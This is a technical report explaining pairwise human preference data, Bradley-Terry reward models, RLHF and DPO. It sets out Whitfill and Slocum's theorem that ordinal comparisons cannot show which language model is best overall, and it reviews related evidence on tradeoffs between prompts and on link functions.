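# What Pairwise Human Preference Data Can and Cannot Show About Which Language Model Is Best

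## What do people compare, and how do the comparisons shape a model?

Pairwise human preference data record which of two possible language model responses to a prompt a person judged better. AI developers use these choices to tune models to favor the responses people prefer, and to rank finished models. The modern form of the method dates from 2017 work on simulated robots and Atari games. Researchers had applied it to language models by 2019, and it took its standard form in 2022 with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI tuned with the help of about 40 contractors.

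A choice between two responses does not show how much better the winner is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) proved in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that, because this information is missing, no algorithm that uses only such choices can always select the model its developer would most prefer.

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response, and the user sees one response sampled from that distribution. Researchers call a model viewed this way a "policy", a rule π that assigns to each prompt x a probability distribution π(· | x) over responses y.

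### What one record holds

An invented example shows the format.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Can I run a petrol generator in my garage if the door is half open? |
| Response A | Yes, a half-open door lets in enough air. |
| Response B | No. Carbon monoxide can build up and kill you even with the door open. Run it outdoors, away from windows. |
| Label | B is better |

In a second record, the prompt asks how long to boil an egg. Both responses give the same correct time, but response A contains a typing error. The label is again "B is better". Neither record indicates that the first win matters more than the second, and neither includes the annotator's reason for the choice or confidence in it.

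Some collection forms do record how strong a preference is. In early work on its Claude models, the AI company Anthropic had annotators answer on an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on these methods, notes that the developers then reduced each answer to a binary label before training. In *Lecture 8* of the accompanying 2026 course, Lambert says that almost everyone does this in practice.

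Rankings of several responses are usually converted into pairs. To gather comparisons faster, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, asked labelers to rank four to nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses yield 6 comparisons and nine yield 36. These pairs overlap heavily. When the team shuffled them all into one dataset, the model overfit after a single pass, so they had to process all the pairs from one prompt together. A ranking still doesn't show how strong each preference is. "A over B over C" leaves open whether the gap between A and B is larger than the gap between B and C.

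Pairwise labels and rankings are therefore *ordinal* data, which record which response is better but not by how much. *Cardinal* data also record how much better, on a scale whose differences have meaning. In a race, finishing places are ordinal and finishing times are cardinal. A survey, *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), counts any numerical rating as cardinal feedback, but Whitfill and Slocum exclude ordinary rating scales because a response rated five out of five is not meaningfully five times as good as one rated one. This report uses the stricter definition because weighing a gain on one prompt against a loss on another requires a unit that means the same thing on both.

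A response-level preference is between two responses to the same prompt, while a model-level preference is between two models across all prompts. Whitfill and Slocum start from a single developer's model-level preferences, which sets aside disagreement between people. Response-level preferences follow from these, because if two models differ on only one prompt, preferring one model means preferring its response to that prompt. Annotators record preferences between single responses, and inferring model-level preferences from those is harder.

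### From choices to scores

Training needs a number to push upward, and a pile of labels is not a number. The usual bridge is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write u(x, y) for the utility of response y to prompt x, meaning how good it is in the eyes of the person choosing. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[u(x,y_1) - u(x,y_2)]\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

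The left side is the probability that the person prefers response y₁ to response y₂. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and the sharpness β sets how steeply that probability rises with the difference in utility. With β = 1, two equally good responses each win half the time. A utility difference of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 5 gives 99.3%. Beyond this point, even a very large further improvement barely changes how often the better response wins.

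Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compared the formula to the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. Because people make careless mistakes even when the right choice is obvious, they adjusted the formula by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Under that assumption, no response can win more than 95% of the time, and a utility advantage of 5 gives a response a 94% chance of winning instead of 99.3%. The function that turns utility differences into choice probabilities is called the link function. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the logistic curve is one of many that would work. With a different curve, the same choices would imply different utility differences.

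Developers then train a reward model, a neural network r(x, y) that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. They adjust it to make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula, with r in place of u and β set to 1. The labels are ordinal, so although the scores look cardinal and one gap can be three times another, the sizes of the gaps come from the formula and from how often the choices went each way.

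Economists call a quantity identified if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) defines identification as whether the data can distinguish the true model from alternatives that would produce the same observations. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, comparisons do not fully identify utilities. Adding 10 to the utility of every response to one prompt leaves the differences between them unchanged, so no number of comparisons would reveal the change. This does no harm, because the shift also leaves the best policy unchanged, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows. Doubling the sharpness β while halving every utility also leaves all choice probabilities unchanged, so the data determine only the product of β and utility. Setting β to 1 is then a harmless convention as long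 as the true β is the same for every prompt.

### From scores to a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model as a stand-in for the human judge. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) laid out the procedure for summaries of Reddit posts as a loop that developers can repeat: collect comparisons, fit a reward model, then train the policy to score highly on it. The last step looks for the policy that achieves

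$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here D is the distribution of prompts, and 𝔼 stands for an average. The first term is the average score of the model's responses. In the second term, π_ref is the starting model, which has normally already learned from responses that people wrote as demonstrations. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. It is the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over responses drawn from π, and it equals zero when the two models behave identically. The weight λ sets the price of moving away from the start. (Many papers write β for this weight, which has nothing to do with the sharpness in the Bradley-Terry formula.)

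The penalty is there because the reward model learned from responses that resemble those of the starting model, and, as Rafailov and colleagues explain, its scores become unreliable on text far from them. Without the penalty, maximizing the score would lead the policy to produce such text. The penalty also keeps the model from converging on a single high-scoring answer.

The optimal policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r(x, y)/λ) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If two responses start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 1, the better one ends up with 73% of their combined probability when λ = 1, 88% when λ = 0.5, and 99.3% when λ = 0.2. A weak penalty (small λ) thus turns a modest reward gap into near-certainty, so the size of the gap matters as well as its direction.

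A penalty of this kind in effect limits which models training can reach. Suppose π* solves the penalized problem and lies at distance ε from the starting model. If another policy within distance ε had a higher average reward, it would incur no larger penalty, so it would score higher than π* on the whole objective, which is impossible because π* is optimal. So π* also has the highest average reward of all policies within distance ε, and raising λ makes ε smaller. Whitfill and Slocum use this equivalence, which optimization theory calls Lagrange duality, to replace the penalty with a feasible set, which consists of the models that are close enough to the starting model and that the network can represent.

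Limits on the feasible set force training to make tradeoffs between prompts. The limit on how much the model can change applies to the average over all prompts, so a large change on one leaves less room for change on the rest. A network of finite size also cannot adjust its behavior on each prompt independently. Without these limits, training could install the best response to every prompt separately and would need only a list of the winning responses.

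Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the solution just described can be read backwards: given a policy, one can work out the reward function for which that policy would be optimal. The reward equals λ log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and since the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between responses to the same prompt, the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can minimize directly on the comparisons:

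$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The average is over the records in the dataset, y_w is the response that won, y_l is the one that lost, and the other symbols are as defined earlier. The loss falls when training raises the winner's probability, relative to the starting model, by more than the loser's. Training gives more weight to pairs that the current policy orders wrongly than to pairs it already orders correctly. That weight reflects the model's error, not how strongly the annotator preferred the winner.

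### Why developers chose comparisons over ratings

Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare video clips rather than score them, mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. Comparisons were also quick. The clips were one to two seconds long, and contractors took three to five seconds on the average query. To remove human error, the team also ran a test in which a program supplied either the true total reward of each clip or just the correct comparison. On the robot tasks, learning from comparisons still worked much better, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size that a network struggled to predict them. On the Atari games, neither method was consistently better. Clips of simulated robots are very different from written answers such as medical advice, so these results are fairly weak support for using comparisons to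 judge language models, a practice that has lasted nearly a decade.

Calibration is also a problem when people rate text, since one annotator's four out of five is another's three. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* adds that raters drift toward the middle of a scale and are swayed by the order in which they see things. A comparison avoids much of this because the same person judges both responses at the same moment, but comparisons are still noisy. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application to text, the authors themselves picked the same best response out of four only about 60% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues found that their trained labelers agreed on about 73% of comparisons.

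The approach still worked. Labelers preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The test used another set of pairwise choices to measure this.

### Where human comparisons enter in 2026

Developers now train models on other signals as well as human comparisons. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, trace the change from InstructGPT's single pipeline to recipes in which developers train many specialist models and merge them into one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the two main alternatives to RLHF. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check the answer. For open-ended tasks, developers write rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria, have another language model judge each criterion, and combine the results into one score. Automatic checks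 are reliable but work only when a program can check the outcome, while reward models built on preferences apply almost anywhere but need preference labels and can be opaque, as *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) puts it.

NVIDIA's open models show unusually clearly where human preferences still enter training. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the company trained a generative reward model, a language model that judges responses by writing out an assessment, on human judgments from its HelpSteer3 dataset, votes from the public comparison site Arena, and synthetic safety data. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) draws on the same sources and has the judge compare every pair of responses that the model produces for a prompt, so the comparisons are still pairwise even though a model makes them. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) applies RLHF after training on automatically checkable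 tasks, to improve instruction-following and the general quality of interaction. The newest release, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), runs both kinds of training together. For the Super model, NVIDIA then adds an "alignment teacher", a chat specialist trained mainly through RLHF on newly collected preference data. The final model learns to imitate this teacher and others for reasoning, software tasks and vision.

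Other developers have moved further from human labels. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces the conventional reward model, which requires extensive human annotation, with rubrics and a generative judge that needs only a small set of human annotations. *Rufus-Air* (2026) keeps the name RLHF but trains against an existing open reward model and collects no new human judgments. According to Lambert, the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, so it is unclear how common each approach is among the leading closed models.

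People's choices have remained more visible in ranking. Visitors to Arena compare responses from two models and pick a winner or declare a tie, and Arena uses the votes to rank models on a widely used leaderboard. Companies also pay for such comparisons. Lambert reports that Arena reached about $100 million in annualized revenue in 2026, within roughly eight months of launching its testing service for businesses.

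## Why do comparisons of responses not show which model is better overall?

Suppose a developer must choose between two finished models after comparing their responses to three prompts. In the example that Whitfill and Slocum use, one prompt is a medical question. Model B makes a dangerous error that model A avoids, a difference worth 100 to the developer. On the other two prompts, B has slightly better spelling and style, which is worth 0.2 per prompt.

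| Prompt | Better response | Value of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Medical question | Model A | 100 |
| Everyday question | Model B | 0.2 |
| Another everyday question | Model B | 0.2 |

Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but model A is better overall by 100 − 0.4 = 99.6. The dataset records which model won each comparison (the middle column) but not by how much (the right-hand column). If the medical difference were also only 0.2, the middle column would be the same, but B would be the right choice.

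Theorem 4.1, the main result of Whitfill and Slocum's paper, shows that no method relying on these records alone can avoid the mistake, even if it is more sophisticated than counting wins.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem treats a training method as a function f. Its inputs are a dataset of comparisons and a feasible set 𝓕 of models, and its output is one model from that set. Write ≿ for the developer's preference over models, so that π ≿ π′ means that π is at least as good as π′, and write C(≿) for the comparisons that a developer with this preference would produce. However many comparisons the dataset contains, no f satisfies

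$$f\big(C(\succsim),\,\mathcal{F}\big)\;\succsim\;\pi\qquad\text{for all }\pi\in\mathcal{F}$$

for every feasible set 𝓕 and every possible preference ≿. In other words, every method will sometimes return a model that the developer likes less than another one it could have returned. RLHF and DPO are both methods of this kind, and so is any future algorithm that learns from the same labels.

A preference is "possible" if it satisfies four standard axioms. Completeness means that the developer can compare any two models, and transitivity means that a developer who prefers model A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Continuity rules out differences of infinite importance, such as a safety failure so bad that no improvement elsewhere could justify even the smallest chance of it. Independence concerns mixtures of models and matters most for the argument below.

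Two models and two prompts are enough for the proof. Model A gives the better response to a medical prompt, and model B gives the better response to a prompt where only style matters. In this example, one developer is building a product for a clinic, and another is building one for a publisher. The numbers below are invented.

| Developer | Value of the better medical response | Value of the better style | Better model |
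|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 100 | 0.2 | Model A |
| Publisher | 0.1 | 0.2 | Model B |

Both developers prefer the accurate medical response and the more polished style, so they label every pair identically. Given the same labels and the same two models, a deterministic method must return the same model to both developers. If it returns A, the publisher gets the worse model, and if it returns B, the clinic does. More labels would not help, because the two developers would agree on those as well. Choosing at random would not help either. A method that picks A with probability p is right for the clinic with probability p and for the publisher with probability 1 − p, so at least one of them gets the better model at most half the time.

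The labels in this argument contain no errors. Real annotators make mistakes, and if they make fewer when more is at stake, their error rates could provide information about the stakes that error-free labels lack.

### Why every prompt has its own scale

The clinic and the publisher are easy to invent because of the form that model-level preferences take. Whitfill and Slocum show, in their Theorem A.1, that a preference satisfies the four axioms exactly when some function r(x, y) exists such that the developer ranks models by

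$$U(\pi)=\sum_{x}\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y).$$

The value of a model is thus a sum over prompts, and each prompt contributes the average value of the model's responses to it.

The sum comes from the independence axiom. Suppose a developer prefers π to π′. Independence requires that mixing each of them with the same third model, in the same proportions, leaves the preference unchanged. A mixture here averages the response probabilities prompt by prompt. Take two prompts, each with a good and a bad response. An equal mixture of a model that is good on both and a model that is bad on both has a 50% chance of giving the good response to each prompt. An equal mixture of a model that is good only on prompt 1 and a model that is good only on prompt 2 has exactly the same chances, so the two mixtures are the same model and must have the same value. Since the value of an equal mixture is the average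 of its parts,

$$U(\text{good, good})+U(\text{bad, bad})=U(\text{good, bad})+U(\text{bad, good}).$$

Rearranging the terms shows that an improvement on prompt 1 is worth the same amount however well the model does on prompt 2, so we can add up the values.

This mathematics is much older than language models. In Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann's 1963 theory of choice under uncertainty, a person chooses among "acts", each of which assigns a lottery over outcomes to every state of the world, such as rain or sunshine. Whitfill and Slocum replace states with prompts and acts with models. Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, give the same representation for states of the world and credit it to a 1970 book by Peter Fishburn.

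The function r is not unique, but a preference over whole models leaves it little freedom. Two functions r and r′ represent the same model-level preference exactly when

$$r'(x,y)=a\,r(x,y)+b(x),\qquad a>0.$$

The constant b(x) can differ from prompt to prompt, but this is harmless, as it is in the Bradley-Terry model. The multiplier a changes the unit of measurement for all prompts at once, like converting dollars to cents.

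Response-level preferences leave much more open. They compare only responses to the same prompt, so they stay the same if each prompt gets a multiplier of its own:

$$r'(x,y)=a(x)\,r(x,y)+b(x),\qquad a(x)>0.$$

With 1,000 prompts, there are 1,000 unknown multipliers. One can serve as the unit, which leaves 999 ratios that we can't learn from comparisons of responses. In the invented example, the clinic's multiplier on the medical prompt is 1,000 times the publisher's, and their multipliers on the style prompt are equal.

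Karni and Schmeidler found the same gap when they compared only acts that differ in a single state s. These comparisons determine the value of outcomes in that state only up to a constant d(s) and a positive multiplier c(s). The multiplier combines how likely the person thinks the state is with how much depends on it. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) note in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* that when beliefs and utilities are both subjective, a high value may come from either.

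Language model developers are somewhat better placed because they can measure part of a prompt's weight. The weight depends on how often users send the prompt and how much a good response matters when they do. Developers can get the frequency from usage logs without asking anyone. They cannot use the logs to determine importance, such as how much more harm a wrong answer about a drug dose would do than a misspelled birthday greeting, and the theorem applies in full to that part of the weight.

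Economists often avoid the problem by assuming that an outcome is worth the same in every state, which makes the scales comparable. Karni and Schmeidler wanted a theory for cases where this assumption fails, such as insurance on a person's life or health, or on an heirloom. For language models, the equivalent assumption would be that a response is worth the same whatever the prompt, which Whitfill and Slocum reject as implausible. For example, "Yes, that's safe" can be an excellent or a deadly response depending on the question.

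### Strength within a prompt is not enough

The proof shows that asking annotators how strongly they prefer one response to another on each prompt would still not establish which model is better overall. Whitfill and Slocum define response-level preferences over lotteries as well as single responses, which captures how strong the preferences are, and the two developers in the proof agree on all of these too.

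Choices involving lotteries show how strongly someone prefers one response to another for the same prompt. Suppose a medical question could get a dangerous, a vague or a correct response. A researcher offers the developer a choice between the vague response for certain and a gamble that gives the correct response with probability q and the dangerous one otherwise. If the developer is indifferent at q = 0.6, the developer values the vague response 60% of the way from the dangerous response to the correct one. With enough such questions, the researcher could place every response to the prompt on a scale from 0 to 1.

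| Developer | Dangerous | Vague | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| Publisher | 0 | 0.06 | 0.1 |

The clinic and the publisher would both be indifferent at 0.6 and produce the same scale from 0 to 1. Their scales for the style prompt could also match. We could not tell from their answers whether the full range on the medical prompt is worth 500 times as much as the full range on the style prompt, as it is for the clinic, or half as much, as it is for the publisher.

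Whitfill and Slocum's proof supports the conclusion that the data must use a common scale across prompts, which is more specific than the need for cardinal feedback that their title refers to. If annotators scored the responses to each prompt from 0 for the worst to 10 for the best, the scores would show how far apart those responses were. They still would not show which model is better overall, because the size of a point could differ between prompts. This is one reason Whitfill and Slocum turn to willingness to pay, since a dollar is the same unit on every prompt.

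### When the best response to each prompt is enough

If training could produce the best response to every prompt separately, the missing multipliers would not matter, because the resulting model would have the highest total under any positive weights. Whitfill and Slocum's proof works because the feasible set contains only models A and B. If it also contained a third model that was accurate on the medical prompt and polished on the style prompt, the disagreement would disappear.

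By the same reasoning, response-level preferences guarantee that a model is the best in the feasible set if and only if no other feasible model does better on any prompt. If a rival did better on even one prompt, a large enough weight on that prompt would make the rival better overall, and the data could not rule out such a weight. The theorem therefore applies whenever doing better on some prompts means doing worse on others.

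The penalty for moving away from the starting model creates such a conflict even for a network with unlimited capacity, because the size of the reward gap on each prompt determines how far the policy moves on that prompt.

A small calculation shows how much getting those sizes wrong can matter. Suppose two prompts, one medical and one about style, are equally common, each has a good and a bad response that start out equally likely, and the penalty weight λ is 1. The true gaps are 4 on the medical prompt and 0.4 on the style prompt. The reward model ranks the responses correctly on both prompts but assigns each a gap of 2, so the trained policy gives the good response 88% of the time on each. The best policy would give it 98% of the time on the medical prompt and 60% on the style prompt. That policy would give the dangerous medical response 2% of the time instead of 12%, while staying slightly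 closer to the starting model on average (a KL divergence of 0.31 instead of 0.33).

A model's limited capacity is another source of conflict. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) describe a language model as sorting user queries into a limited number of internal categories, then applying one of the strategies it learned in pretraining. There are far more queries than categories, since even two variants of the same mathematics problem count as different queries. Some queries that would be better served by different strategies therefore fall into the same category and get the same strategy. For example, a model cannot always recognize in advance whether a mathematics problem calls for a clean, direct solution or a careful one with a lot of backtracking.

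### Does training really trade prompts off?

Whitfill and Slocum looked for such conflicts in an actual DPO run by tracking the loss on each of 100 validation examples. The average loss fell as usual, but 27% of the examples had a higher loss than at the start of training.

Training begins with the policy equal to the starting model, so every pair starts with the same loss, log 2 or about 0.69. Roughly a quarter of the pairs have a higher loss after training, which means that training shifted the model toward the losing response on those pairs.

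Whitfill and Slocum take this as evidence that DPO makes tradeoffs between prompts without any data on how to make them. The evidence is suggestive but does not establish a tradeoff. These were validation examples, and a model can get worse on examples outside its training data because it generalizes poorly. Some of the labels may also have been wrong. In either case, the model would not have had to get worse on these prompts to improve on others. With only 100 examples, the true share could also plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 36%.

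More direct evidence comes from work on mathematical reasoning, where an automatic check replaces human preferences. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) defines two prompts as interfering negatively if a small change to the network's parameters that raises the success rate on one lowers it on the other. The paper measures this by comparing the prompts' gradients, the directions in which to move the parameters to improve success on each prompt. In two reasoning models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the gradients for very hard problems tended to point against the average gradient, so progress on those problems tended to reduce average success. The comparison covered only problems at the extremes of difficulty and used only the final hidden layer, so it does not show how common interference is across ordinary prompts.

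They also ran a training experiment that closely mirrors the theorem. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt at a problem is correct, and pass@8 is the chance that at least one of eight attempts is. On any single problem, whatever raises one measure also raises the other. Across many problems, they differ only in how much each problem counts. If p is the success rate of a single attempt, training for pass@8 weights each problem by 8(1 − p)⁷, so a problem the model solves 10% of the time counts nearly five million times as much as one it solves 90% of the time.

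Barakat and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for pass@8 in five separate runs. On average, pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5%, while pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. The two objectives agreed on every prompt and differed only in how they weighed the prompts, like those of the clinic and the publisher, yet training for one worsened the other.

Training can still improve a model overall despite conflicts of this kind. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares a model trained only on mathematics with one trained on several kinds of task, using 64 attempts at each of the 30 problems in a 2025 mathematics competition. The broader training helped on 16 problems, hurt on 11 and made no difference on 3, and the gains outweighed the losses overall. Some of the small differences may be sampling noise. The gains and losses were easy to add up because each problem counts the same in the competition,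 but a developer of a general assistant has no such scoring rule.

A penalty on change does not prevent the losses either. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) trained models on about 40,000 mathematics problems and found that learning to solve some of them made correct solutions to others less likely. Average accuracy on a single attempt kept rising, which hid the losses, but after about 300 training steps the chance of solving a problem within 256 attempts fell below that of the original model. The standard safeguards, including a KL penalty, did not prevent this decline.

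All three studies used automatically checked answers. Shared parameters also link prompts in preference training, so some interference is likely there, but the studies do not measure how much.

### How much depends on the assumptions?

Independence is the most questionable of the four axioms. It fails whenever the value of one response depends on the quality of another, as with two halves of a travel plan that are useful only together. *On Continuity of Separately Convex Preferences and Correspondences* (2023) gives a simple formula for this kind of preference:

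$$V(f_1,f_2)=f_1+f_2+\gamma f_1 f_2.$$

Here f₁ and f₂ are the quality of the two halves, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A perfect second half adds 1 to the total value when the first half is worthless and 1 + γ when the first half is perfect. Each half looks normal on its own because the total value rises in a straight line with its quality when the other half is held fixed. But unless γ is zero, the total value can't be written as a sum of separate scores for the two halves.

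People also violate independence in simple choices about money. Koch and colleagues describe two experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, based on a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais. Most people preferred $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000. When the experimenters divided both probabilities by four, most people preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Each new option is equivalent to a 25% chance of getting the original option and a 75% chance of getting nothing, so under independence the preference should not have changed.

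The impossibility result holds even without the independence axiom. The clinic and the publisher both satisfy the axiom, so dropping it only adds more kinds of developer for a method to serve. But the proposed repair depends on the axiom. If a model's value is not a sum over prompts, then scoring each response separately and adding up the scores can select the wrong model even when every score is accurate.

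Whitfill and Slocum also assume a single developer whose preferences the labels accurately reflect. This strengthens the result, since the problem would remain even if one perfectly consistent person labeled every pair. Their assumption that this person can compare any two models is harder to accept. They note that a labeler might need weeks to decide between GPT-4o and Grok 3. A developer who has never considered how many polished paragraphs are worth one avoided overdose may have no settled preference between two models. In that case, better data collection would not be enough, because the developer would first have to decide how to weigh the prompts.

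The theorem also sets a very high standard by requiring a method to work for every possible preference and every feasible set, so a single failure is enough to prove the theorem. It does not show how often a method will fail or how serious the failures will be. A feasible set with only two models may also seem artificial. Zhao and colleagues partly answer this objection by proving, within their framework of queries and strategies, that for any pretrained model and training algorithm, some utility function exists for which the algorithm falls short, even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. However, that utility function need not resemble what any actual developer wants.

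Developers know a good deal about which prompts matter. For example, a question about chest pain probably matters more than a request for a limerick. A developer could therefore start with a prior, or set of beliefs, about the weight of each prompt and choose the model with the highest expected value. Because a model's total value is a sum over prompts, this requires only the expected weight of each prompt.

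In the opening example, even a rough prior would be enough to choose a model. Suppose the developer knows that the two style gains are worth 0.2 each but is unsure whether the medical difference is worth 100 or only 0.1. Model A has the higher expected value if the chance of the larger figure is above about 0.3%. A developer who had no idea which prompts mattered would assign the same expected value to a win on each of the three prompts, so model B would come out ahead by two wins to one. Counting every win equally therefore also relies on a prior, one that ignores the content of the prompts.

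This is a good objection to any claim that developers who use comparisons are choosing blindly. It does not contradict the theorem, because the information about importance comes from the prior, not the comparisons. Comparisons also cannot correct a mistaken prior. The clinic's and the publisher's preferences predict exactly the same labels, so a developer who starts out thinking the publisher's weights are ten times as likely as the clinic's will still think so after a billion labels.

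A prior also works only for qualities the developer knows to look for. Zhao and colleagues give the example of backtracking, when a model stops and revises its reasoning. Annotators may mark it down on problems where it turns out to be unnecessary, although it helps a great deal on harder ones. A developer who knows this can instruct annotators not to penalize it. But developers hope that training will also produce useful strategies nobody anticipated, and they cannot write instructions to protect those.

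## Does inconsistency in the answers reveal how strong a preference is?

The clinic and the publisher label every pair identically because neither makes mistakes. If real annotators make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality, then how often one response wins gives information about how much better it is.

Suppose both developers answer according to the Bradley-Terry model with sharpness β = 1. The better medical response is worth 100 to the clinic, which would choose it almost every time. It is worth only 0.1 to the publisher, which would choose it 52.5% of the time. The better style is worth 0.2 to the publisher, which would choose it 55% of the time. An algorithm that saw enough repeated answers could now tell the two developers apart and give each the right model, although reliably distinguishing the publisher's two frequencies would take roughly 3,000 answers on each pair.

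### From frequencies to utility differences

If a response wins with frequency p, we can recover the utility difference by running the Bradley-Terry formula backwards:

$$u(x,y_1)-u(x,y_2)=\frac{1}{\beta}\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The logarithm on the right is the log-odds of winning. With β = 1, a response that wins 60% of the time is better by 0.4, and one that wins 98% of the time is better by 3.9. The second improvement would therefore be worth nearly ten of the first. Any other known link function would also work if it always rises, because we could invert it.

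In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) proved a theorem based on this idea. Their method connects a human judge to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that takes numerical rewards. It keeps a list of the reward functions that fit the judge's answers so far. When the algorithm requests a reward for some piece of behavior, such as a complete response, the method checks whether the functions on the list give roughly the same value. If they do, it returns that value without consulting the judge. Otherwise, the judge compares the behavior with a fixed reference many times, and the method averages the answers, converts the average into a reward difference, and removes the functions that no longer fit. They proved that any learning algorithm that tolerates small errors in its rewards will then find a nearly optimal policy, after no more trial runs than it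 would need with the true rewards.

Comparisons are therefore enough when four conditions hold. The developer must know the link function, the true reward function must be among the initial candidates, and the judge's repeated answers must vary independently. The link function must also have a slope of at least some α > 0 over the whole range of utility differences, because where it is flat, very different utility differences produce almost the same choice frequency.

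Under the slope condition, the guarantee can require a large number of questions, because that number grows with 1/α² and the slope of the logistic curve shrinks exponentially as differences grow. With β = 1, the slope is about 0.0066 at a difference of 5 and 0.000045 at a difference of 10, so doubling the range multiplies the required number of questions by more than 20,000.

Ordinary preference data also contains nothing like the fixed reference. For a language model, raters would have to compare an answer about a drug dose with, for example, a poem written for another user. Using one reference response per prompt would also work, because adding a constant to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change how those responses compare, but only if the same link applies to every prompt. Zhao and colleagues are more pessimistic about noise as a remedy, and prove that an impossibility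 remains in their framework under a Bradley-Terry model with linear scores.

### When the link is unknown or the answers are perfect

Wang and colleagues also showed why they needed their conditions. If the link is unknown, the best policy can be impossible to determine, even when only two links are possible and the choice probabilities are known exactly (Lemma 2).

The proof uses three outcomes, which we can think of as a good, a middling and a bad response. The good response beats the middling one 70% of the time, the middling one beats the bad one 80% of the time, and the good one beats the bad one 90.3% of the time. The logistic link explains these figures. So does a link made of two straight lines, which rises with a slope of 1 up to a difference of 0.3 and with a slope of 0.516 after that. The two links imply different utilities:

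| | Logistic link | Two-line link |
|---|---|---|
| Good response | 0.847 | 0.2 |
| Middling response | 0 | 0 |
| Bad response | −1.386 | −0.3 |
| Risky policy, on average | −0.024 | 0.005 |
| Better policy | Safe | Risky |

The safe policy always gives the middling response. The risky one gives the good response 61% of the time and the bad one 39%. (The published proof swaps these percentages, which would make the safe policy better under both links.) The same ambiguity affects tradeoffs between prompts, because the gap between middling and bad is 1.64 times the gap between good and middling under one link and 1.5 times under the other.

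The example shows that the best policy is indeterminate, but choosing the wrong one would do little harm. Under either link, the two policies differ by only about 1% of the distance between the good and the bad response.

In Lemma 3, the judge never errs, so the good response always beats the middling one, which always beats the bad one. Utilities of 0.5, 0 and −1 fit these answers perfectly, and so do utilities of 1, 0 and −0.5. A policy that always gives the middling response is worth 0 in both cases. A policy that gives the good and the bad response equally often is worth −0.25 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, so no number of answers can show which policy is better.

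Consistent answers therefore make it harder to tell how strong a preference is. A team that keeps only the majority label for each pair, or dismisses annotators who contradict themselves, discards the errors it could have used to estimate that strength.

An unknown link matters less when the data contain many overlapping comparisons. Suppose A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 73% of the time, and A beats C 88% of the time. If one link applies throughout, the gap between A and B equals the gap between B and C, so 88% must correspond to twice the gap that 73% does, whatever the link's shape. Kallus (2025) proved in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* that if such chains of comparisons cover gaps of every size, including very small ones, the choice probabilities determine the best policy within a given distance of the starting model. Wang and colleagues' example has only three comparisons,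 so a second link can also fit them.

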